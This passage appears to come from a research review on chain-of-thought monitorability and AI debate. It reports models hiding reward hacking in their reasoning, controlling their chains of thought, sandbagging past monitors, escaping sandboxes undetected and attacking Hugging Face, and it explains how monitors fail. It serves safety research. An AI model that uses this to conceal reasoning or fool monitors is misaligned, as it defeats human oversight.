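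The note suggests two mechanisms for what it calls feedback spillover. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in one may avoid it in the other. Second, the output depends on the reasoning before it. Reasoning that never mentions cheating makes an innocent-looking output more likely, so training that rewards such outputs also reinforces that reasoning.

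Using separate models for the reasoning and the output addresses the shared weights. In the detector task, this sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but results varied greatly between runs. To address the second mechanism, one of the researchers suggested changing the training step, in a reply to a reader's comment on the note. If g(reasoning) and g(output) are the weight changes that make each text more likely, an ordinary step is

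(task reward − penalty) × (g(reasoning) + g(output))

The modified step removes the penalty from the first part:

task reward × g(reasoning) + (task reward − penalty) × g(output)

The reasoning then receives credit only for helping with the task. The reply reports no test of this idea.

Readers objected that a small model may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its output, and that avoiding a single word may only mean that training made that word less likely everywhere. When the researchers penalized "ground truth", for example, the model usually wrote "answer" instead, which hides very little. The objection about single words doesn't apply to the judge experiment, but there the share of successful attempts fell from 93.8% to 82.6%. In one run four times as long, the share recovered to 87% and the model mentioned the checking program even less. The cheating also needed little reasoning,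 so the experiment does not show that models can hide a long plan in this way.

### Rewards that contradict the instructions

Reasoning can also become uninformative when nobody penalizes any wording. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models that received the same instructions but different rewards. One model in each pair earned reward for following the instructions, and the other for doing something else:

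- exceeding a word limit that the instructions told it to respect
- preferring Gemini's answers to Claude's when people had rated them equally good
- writing code that passed some tests but failed others

The researchers used three open models with between 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. By the end of training, the models trained with wrong rewards did the wrong thing 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor flagged only 18% of these cases. The models mostly reasoned about the instructions, whatever they went on to do. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times that many words.

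A more capable monitor was slightly better at catching the length and code behaviors but no better at catching the bias toward Gemini, which the reasoning rarely mentioned. Removing the word limit from the instructions did not help on average, so the problem does not require an open contradiction. According to Yan and Hewitt, earlier work showed that reasoning can become obfuscated when its reward conflicts with the reward for the output.

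These rewards are more extreme than most real mistakes. A faulty set of tests usually accepts some bad code, but the one in this experiment gave no reward for code that passed every test. The models may also have learned simple habits, such as writing more, without forming a plan they could have reported. A monitor reading the reasoning would miss such habits just as it would miss a concealed plan, but the habits are weaker evidence of deception.

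Anwar and colleagues found the same problem with less extreme rewards. In one task, a program that graded math answers also accepted any negative number, and the instructions hinted at this. In another, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and the reward checked only whether the result was valid Lean, so a meaningless statement could pass. In both tasks, the monitor became much less accurate even when the reward ignored the reasoning. The model wrote what looked like honest work, including correct steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw.

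An AI rater scored the final models' reasoning for coverage (how complete it is) and legibility on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scales. The last row shows results from training with an added reward for informative reasoning.

| Reward | Python: coverage / legibility | Math: coverage / legibility | Lean: coverage / legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 / 4.00 | 2.13 / 3.97 | 0.98 / 4.00 |
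| Task and monitor approval | 1.67 / 4.00 | 3.27 / 3.95 | 0.97 / 4.00 |
| Task, approval and informative reasoning | 2.60 / 3.99 | 3.33 / 3.95 | 2.47 / 4.00 |

Legibility was almost perfect in every case, even when the reasoning concealed cheating. Coverage is also an unreliable warning. In the Python and math tasks, coverage rose when the researchers rewarded the model for winning the monitor's approval, even though this made the monitor less accurate.

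*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on answers can make reasoning more useful to a monitor, though the gains are negligible on excessively hard problems. This is compatible with training making reasoning less useful in other cases. Reasoning about how to follow the instructions is a good guide to what the model will do if the reward matches those instructions, but it may lead a monitor to predict the wrong behavior if the reward favors something else.

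### Telling the model what the reward favors

Yan and Hewitt noticed that models discuss what is in their instructions, so they tried describing the reward there. A developer may not know that a reward is faulty, so the method has to infer the description from an earlier training run. It selects the questions on which rewards varied most and shows another language model the outputs and their rewards. That model proposes eight descriptions, and the method keeps the one that most improves an untrained model's reward.

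Training then restarts from the original model, which is given the description in half of its attempts at each question. The method trains the model to produce the successful attempts from the question alone, so that it learns to mention what the reward favors even without a description.

The share of wrong behavior that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. Both overall scores, which also count false alarms, improved, from 0.13 to 0.37 and from 0.17 to 0.59. False alarms increased for some of the correctly trained models. In the answer-comparison task, for instance, the inferred description included an instruction to aim for a tie regardless of quality. This was correct for answers that people had rated equally, but the monitor flagged it as suspicious.

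This method makes misbehavior visible but does little to prevent it. The average rate of wrong behavior fell only from 87% to 79%. The description may be more useful to the developer than to the model, because a developer who reads that the reward favors failing code can fix the reward before training again.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt X, reasoning Z and output O, it is the average of

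log₂ (P(O | X, Z) ÷ P(O | X))

Suppose a model writes honest code half the time and cheats half the time. If a reader can always tell from its reasoning which it will do, the mutual information between the reasoning and that choice is 1 bit. If the model writes the same reasoning in both cases, the mutual information is zero.

Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can help a monitor only if it has some mutual information with the output, but that this is not enough. Reasoning might reveal the names of a program's variables without revealing whether the program cheats. If Y is the property that the monitor wants to detect, then

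I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

where I stands for mutual information. The first term on the right is what the reasoning reveals about cheating, and the second is what it reveals about everything else in the output. Only the first helps the monitor. In nats, the most that reading the reasoning can add to an ideal monitor's accuracy is √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)). If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about cheating, the improvement is therefore at most 20 percentage points.

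To turn this into a reward, the researchers have the model write 16 attempts at the same problem. They compare an output's probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all 16. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is log₂(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits. They then adjust for the length of the output. The method doesn't need labels showing which attempts cheated or a monitor to approve the text.

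When the researchers added this reward to the task reward and the monitor's approval, the model stopped cheating on the Python problems and never started cheating on the math problems. Cheating on the Lean task declined but did not disappear. On the Python and math problems, the monitor became about as accurate as when the researchers directly rewarded reasoning that led it to the right verdict. Rewarding that reasoning directly requires knowing which outputs cheat.

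### Repairing a model that already hides its cheating

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a second team (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) rewarded mutual information in a separate stage of training, with no reward for the task or for a monitor's approval. They started with a model that had learned to cheat on Python problems and hide it. They concentrated the reward on the less informative chains of thought and limited how far training could change the model's outputs after any given reasoning.

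| Model | Cheating | Correct code | Cheating flagged | Honest attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

In 1,000 attempts, the original model would cheat about 850 times without the monitor noticing. After training with the limit, it would do so about 170 times. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. After training without the limit, the model cheated even less, but about two thirds of its programs failed even the visible tests.

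The paper describes two ways such training can work: revelation, where the model keeps its behavior but describes it more openly, and replacement, where it switches to different reasoning and different behavior. Replacement seems to have mattered more here. When the researchers gave the original model the new model's reasoning, it wrote correct code 47.6% of the time, almost as often as the new model. The original model could already turn honest reasoning into working code, but it rarely produced that reasoning.

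In another test, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. Its training documents described a monitor and the threat of shutdown but contained no examples of disguised reasoning. Mutual-information training reduced explicit denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases with a defect, and the share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The training also restored some of the monitorability that a model lost when Anwar and colleagues rewarded it for short reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, it recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Accuracy did not fall, so the main drawback of making the reasoning more legible was longer text. Researchers deliberately created the problems in all of these models, and the method might work less well on problems that arise naturally in stronger models.

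### Can a model game the new reward?

A model could raise the mutual information between its reasoning and its output by copying the output into the reasoning. In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling a 120-billion-parameter model how the reward worked and training it on science questions. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% when the prompt said that the reward favored reasoning that made the answer predictable, and to 26.0% when the prompt explained exactly how the reward was calculated and how to exploit it.

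A judge model found open attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of cases, and the researchers saw no meaningful difference in mutual information. Repeating an answer gains little if most other attempts reach the same answer, because their reasoning predicts it too. But the large increase in copying shows that the model responded to information about the reward. A more capable model, or one trained for more than 500 steps, might find a strategy that works better.

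A more serious weakness is that the reward allows a private code. It is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so text that only the model understands can get full credit. In the equation experiment, one of five runs with this reward ended with the highest mutual information, but the monitor almost always predicted that its reasoning would lead to a wrong answer. The model had also become very bad at solving the equations, so the monitor was often right and the code was of little use.

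The limit in the later method makes it harder for the model to develop a private code, because the model is penalized if familiar reasoning starts to lead to different outputs. The limit offers less protection against a code the model can already interpret. Using another model's probabilities to measure mutual information would address this more directly, but Anwar and colleagues expect that measure to be harder to estimate and optimize.

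### Should developers train reasoning at all?

Korbak and colleagues make the main case for not grading a model's reasoning during training, which is that ungraded reasoning can reveal intentions the model has learned to keep out of its output. They also worry about indirect pressure. For instance, companies that show reasoning to users may feel they have to train it to look safe for legal or commercial reasons.

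They do not argue for an absolute ban on training on reasoning. Such training might make reasoning safer, and it could help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. If it greatly improved a model's behavior and only slightly reduced monitorability, they think a developer could reasonably accept the loss. They recommend measuring monitorability throughout training and, if it declines, returning to an earlier version of the model.

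The experiments with wrong rewards weaken the case for a simple rule against training on reasoning, because monitorability can decline even when developers follow that rule. They do not show that every kind of training on reasoning is safe. Unlike the mutual-information reward, rewarding a monitor's approval gives the model an incentive to fool a particular monitor. Developers who use the mutual-information reward could still keep a monitor out of training and check whether it detects known cases of cheating.

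### Reasoning that reached the graders by accident

Leaving reasoning untrained also requires careful engineering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes to the system that calculated rewards. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders also had access to the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether to avoid this.

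Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward system would probably have revealed the larger error. A sample of that size has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one input with reasoning if 8% of inputs contain it, but only about a 1% chance if 0.01% do. An automated test could find rarer cases by changing only the reasoning in many episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

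OpenAI found a similar problem after building a system to look for it. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, graders that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. The reviewer considered this moderately strong evidence that the error had done little harm.

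The tests could still miss a rare but important change. The reviewer imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses reward each time. That would be only about 15 attempts in every million, too few to change an average score, but training is so large that they might still teach the model not to mention the desire. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed this kind of evidence at perhaps 3%.

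The reviewer also warns against focusing too much on these accidents, because penalties on outputs, or training on text from earlier models, could plausibly affect reasoning more than a small amount of accidental grading. Outsiders can judge this only if companies publish enough information. OpenAI has said that it will report monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps monitors. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them discloses all four.

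## Can newer models keep important reasoning out of the text?

Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning shows. Both abilities make a chain of thought weaker evidence of what a model is doing. In 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured large increases in both, most clearly in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In tests, monitors that also see a model's actions still catch nearly all sabotage, but they are poor at detecting when a model deliberately underperforms.

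### When a model needs the text

The chain of thought is informative on hard problems because a long series of dependent steps has to pass through it. A 100-layer network can run at most 100 layers in sequence to produce one token, but up to 100,000 over 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

If a problem fits within the layers, the model may still write out its reasoning, but only out of habit. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives two reasons why monitoring the text works at all: models have to write out difficult reasoning, and they struggle to leave information out of it even when told to. Two abilities undermine these reasons:

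- No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without a chain of thought (CoT).
- CoT controllability is how well a model can control properties of its chain of thought, such as its wording or subject.

A model that can do the hard steps of a task without writing them down may still write informative text, and one that can only control what its text reveals still has to write those steps down in some form. A model with both abilities could do a task while its text reveals nothing about it, even if its developer never applied the kinds of training that produce obfuscated reasoning.

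### Control over the text

In March 2026, reasoning models still had little control over their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes CoT-Control, a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. OpenAI used harmless instructions because it is hard to measure how a model would behave if it had a real incentive to avoid a monitor.

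OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models usually understood the task, since they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on math cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

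OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. It also said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

Six months later, they had risen sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for Astra's release, compares Astra with two earlier models on the question-answering part of CoT-Control. It also reports results from a separate AISI test.

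| Model | CoT-Control, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% |

OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length because short texts are easier to control and Astra tends to write less. AISI found that Astra also compresses its reasoning more than the earlier models. Astra may therefore cover more of a problem in the same number of tokens. If so, a comparison at equal length understates how much of its reasoning Astra can control.

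Models' control over their reasoning still weakens as the reasoning gets longer. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, says that even recent models struggle to keep following such an instruction over tens of thousands of words. The tests also gave models explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models shape their reasoning this way in ordinary use.

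### Solving problems without writing

AISI uses competition math problems to measure how capable models are without written reasoning (no-CoT). It estimates how long a strong competition student would need for each problem, then finds the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" is a measure of problem difficulty, not of how long the model takes.

According to the system card, AISI estimated Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. 凤凰网科技 reported that, by December, AISI put Astra's horizon at about 40 minutes and the highest among previously tested models at about 6 minutes.

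AISI warned in the system card that Astra's figure might be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems during training. The test also covers only math. A model that can solve a 40-minute math problem in its layers may not be able to plan 40 minutes of computer work without writing anything, because that work also involves reacting to events. But some misbehavior needs very little planning, so a much shorter horizon could be enough for it.

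### Where the two abilities come from

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for causes at each stage of a model's development. They report that no-CoT capability improves as perplexity falls in the base model, which has learned only to predict text. Some changes in architecture also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability.

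The link with perplexity makes sense because human writing often skips steps. A textbook may give the result of a calculation without the working, and a model that predicts the result well has probably done some of the calculation in its layers. Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of early training, so developers cannot easily avoid this unwritten reasoning without making their models less capable.

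draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has. A correlation across models cannot fully separate the effect of better prediction from that of size or newer training data, which often improve at the same time. It could still help a developer forecast how much a planned model will be able to do without writing.

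The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March study, in which such training greatly reduced controllability. But the March result came from one 7-billion-parameter model trained only on math. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that modern models increasingly mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between the output they grade and the reasoning they try to leave alone. Training on math alone would not blur that line, which could explain why the two results differ.

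Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that could leave something out of its reasoning may not do so. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

### Recurrent depth

Recurrent depth lets a model do more computation before it writes a token. An ordinary Transformer passes each token through every layer once, while a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, runs a block of layers several times, feeding the output of each run into the next.

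Suppose a network has 100 layers and runs a block of 20 of them four times. It then does 80 + (4 × 20) = 160 layers of successive computation per token, with the weights of only 100. The extra computation produces no text, because each pass through the block outputs lists of numbers. A model that repeats the block a few times would still need a chain of thought for long problems, but one that could repeat it without limit might never need one.

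Looped Transformers are attractive because of their efficiency. In the *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, Kahn (2026) cites studies in which these models matched standard Transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power.

The news site The Information reported in early September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This rules out very long hidden reasoning before each token. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison does not show how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol.

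OpenAI denies that the new architecture explains Astra's lower monitorability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at the company, attributed the decline to greater intelligence. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter reasoning. But Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve what models can do without a chain of thought, so looping may have contributed even if it was not the main cause. If OpenAI is right, the problem will be harder to fix, because a company can give up an architecture more easily than a more capable model.

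Several of the experts Kahn interviewed or quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and repeating the block many more times. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. Investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

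### What monitors saw in Astra

OpenAI tested Astra with three kinds of monitor: one that saw only the reasoning, one that saw only actions and outputs, and one that saw everything. In tests that gave the model no reason to hide anything, the reasoning-only monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter and less informative reasoning. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap disappeared, although its reasoning remained less faithful or less legible in tests involving health questions and destructive actions.

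The action-only monitor scored higher on Astra than on Sol, but only part of that improvement was real. In two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. In another, Astra scored better because it was worse at concealing a forbidden task, not because it was less inclined to. Some of the remaining difference came from monitors misjudging Sol. The monitor that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

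OpenAI also instructed the models to misbehave without getting caught. Astra was much better than Sol at committing sabotage without the reasoning-only monitor detecting it. A specialized monitor that also had access to the models' actions caught almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI's regular monitoring system did less well because it sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the highest priority level, which immediately alerts the security team.

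In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. The reasoning-only monitor caught every successful attack when OpenAI didn't mention monitoring. It caught substantially fewer when OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, even without asking Astra to evade the monitor. The monitor that saw everything still caught every attack. The drop matters more than the controllability scores because Astra changed its reasoning without being told to. But OpenAI had told Astra to attack, which it rarely did on its own.

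Astra did not seem able to hide reasoning that it had to write down. OpenAI gave it math problems that took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to solve them secretly during a programming task. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected this. OpenAI takes this as evidence against steganography and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to misbehavior that needs no written reasoning.

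That limit may be less strict than it sounds. The monitor had to detect irrelevant math, which stands out in a programming task. Harmful work might share much of its reasoning with legitimate work, which would leave a monitor less to detect.

Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80. If Astra received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved 50 times at the same detection rate, or 100 times at half that rate. Monitors that see actions performed well, so such a large drop in detection is unlikely, but the flag count alone cannot rule it out. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes the two trends as a seesaw, in which models may be getting safer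 while becoming harder to monitor.

### Can actions replace the reasoning?

One reply to these findings is that monitors don't need the reasoning if they can see what a model does. A model that deletes files or copies its own weights has to issue commands, however little it writes beforehand. The sabotage and decoy tests support this reply for plainly harmful actions, at least when a monitor knows what to look for.

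AISI's results are less encouraging. Drawing on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues predicted in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) that the foundations of oversight would erode without effective intervention. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models and summarized its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

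In one test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. The table shows the share of attempts in the weakest sandbox that succeeded without setting off an alarm, as reported by 凤凰网科技.

| Model | Undetected escapes |
|---|---|
| Earlier models | under 15% |
| DERWENT (a code name; developer undisclosed) | 32% |
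| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 45% |

These figures exclude rounds in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its rounds, so about 16% of all its rounds ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, which suggests long sequences of actions still give a monitor plenty of evidence. The test therefore shows a worsening trend in easy conditions, not how often a released model would escape from a well-protected system.

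A model's actions reveal much less when it misbehaves by failing to act. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to appear less dangerous. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that saw only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which saw everything except the instructions to sandbag, caught almost none of either model's.

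A deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake, so a monitor needs evidence of intent. Developers can look for inconsistent results across many tests, but this takes longer and may not explain any particular answer. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra could also make itself less monitorable when asked to, so a model might distort the tests that measure monitorability.

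### Can activations replace it?

Activations, the numbers inside the network, are another possible substitute. Recurrent depth removes text but not activations, so a model that sandbags may still represent that intention somewhere in its layers. Natural-language descriptions of activations can give auditors useful leads, but too many of their specific claims are false to use them as a record of what a model was thinking. Probes are more reliable for information that researchers choose in advance, so they are better for monitoring a known problem than for reconstructing an unexpected one, which the Hugging Face investigators had to do.

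Developers may also be able to keep the text informative when the model no longer needs it. Anwar and colleagues tried their mutual-information training on models whose reasoning had not deteriorated. Monitors and probes then predicted unsafe responses better, and the reasoning had more influence on the final answers. But if a model could do without the text, the text's usefulness to a monitor would depend on this training continuing to work, rather than on a limit built into the network.

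People outside the companies often see only summaries of the reasoning. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI also ran out of time to test Astra as an agent and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

AISI still considers monitoring useful but says other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", though Gizmodo notes that the company did not explain how it would define that limit.

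## Do readable debates lead a judge to the right answer?

Reading a debate between two AI models can help a weaker judge reach the right answer, but less reliably than the theory suggests. In experiments, debate has helped most when the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge, or when the judge checked their claims. A dishonest debater can still build an argument in which every step seems plausible and neither debater can find the flaw, and no one has solved this problem.

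### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to argue against each other. Two models each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The paper's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth, and judges can get correct answers to questions they could not have answered alone.

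Debaters have to make legible arguments because they gain nothing from one the judge cannot follow. Nothing else about the models has to be legible, so Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would not make the models less capable.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places. If a debate has six statements and there are ten options for each, a million debates are possible, but the judge reads just one. This works only if the debaters keep to one line of argument, so Alice would lose if she switched her answer to Hawaii.

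Later experiments added limits, such as 100 words per turn, or had debaters quote from a story that the judge couldn't see.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. In the analogy, the human judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this algorithm can solve the problems in the class P. If a model proposes solutions and the algorithm only checks them, the two can solve the problems in NP, a class that includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two debaters and enough turns, the algorithm can correctly judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however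 long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below 2^20 (about a million), and also gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

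The judge may not even have to read most of the debate, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Alice writes out every step of a computation, each of which combines two earlier values, and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. For a computation of s steps, this takes

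log₂(s) + 3 bits

or about 23 bits for a million steps.

Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and will find any error. Real models may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They blocked several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, one rule stopped debaters from changing what they claimed to have meant by an ambiguous statement. It let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that had not seen the rest of the debate.

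In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, so at least one step must be wrong too, but neither knows which. The researchers found no fix for this problem, which is different from obfuscated reasoning in a model's chain of thought.

A simple example uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but nobody has a practical way to find out which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust claims about factoring. But as far as they could tell, a debater could build less recognizable arguments of this kind for every physics question they studied.

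To build such an argument, a debater picks a claim that supports the answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for it and then adds more claims of the same kind. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000. The argument then almost certainly contains at least one false claim, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

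Suppose an argument has 100 equally plausible steps, one of which is wrong. If the honest debater can only guess, a single challenge finds the error 1% of the time, and challenges to 50 different steps find it half the time. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error, checking one step and finding it correct raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.3%. Finding 50 steps correct raises it to only 67%.

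The judge could reject every long argument that a single undiscovered error would ruin. This would stop the dishonest debater, but it would also reject a sound argument of 100 steps, because the judge can't tell the two apart. In both cases, one debater says that a flaw is unlikely, the other says there is probably one somewhere, and the steps the judge checks turn out to be correct.

Two honest arguments in Barnes and Christiano's experiments each contained about 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

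A judge can check even a long argument if it can survive a few errors. If an argument fails only when at least 20 of its 100 steps are wrong, checking ten steps at random will find a wrong step in a failed argument about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify arguments that are either short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

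An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making debaters write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. An honest debater can then win with limited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) considers the requirement to write everything out a significant sacrifice. For instance, a model that wrote a program would have to document how and why every piece of it works.

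### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol, Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims. Her opponent Bob, the estimator, now only has to give reasonable probabilities rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
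3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of subclaims is to be true.
4. A random draw from Bob's new estimates decides which subclaims count as true for scoring, and therefore whether the main claim does.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the new main claim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

Alice's score for each round is

weight × direction × (result − Bob's earlier estimate)

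where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The result is 1 if the main claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

The argument with 100 steps shows why obfuscation stops working. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten groups of ten steps, and one step is wrong. Bob knows the main claim is false and gives it a probability of 0. He estimates that exactly one group contains the error and that each group is equally likely to be the one, so each has a 90% chance of being sound. These estimates are consistent with the 0 he gave the main claim, because the ten groups are never all sound together. Alice picks a group, and Bob gives each of its steps a 99% chance of being right.

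A human then checks one step. If Alice has said that 99% is too low, her average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice can profit only by knowing something about where the error is that Bob's estimates miss.

A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all 100 steps are right. An honest Alice would then gain only 0.01 in the last round, even though Bob's first estimate was completely wrong. The protocol therefore gives later rounds more weight, and its guarantee of rewarding honesty holds only if Alice's argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the main claim's answer has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

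If a main claim requires ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the main claim certain to be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a case where two thirds of studies support a drug and the main claim is that most do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

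They prove two results, where d is the depth of the argument:

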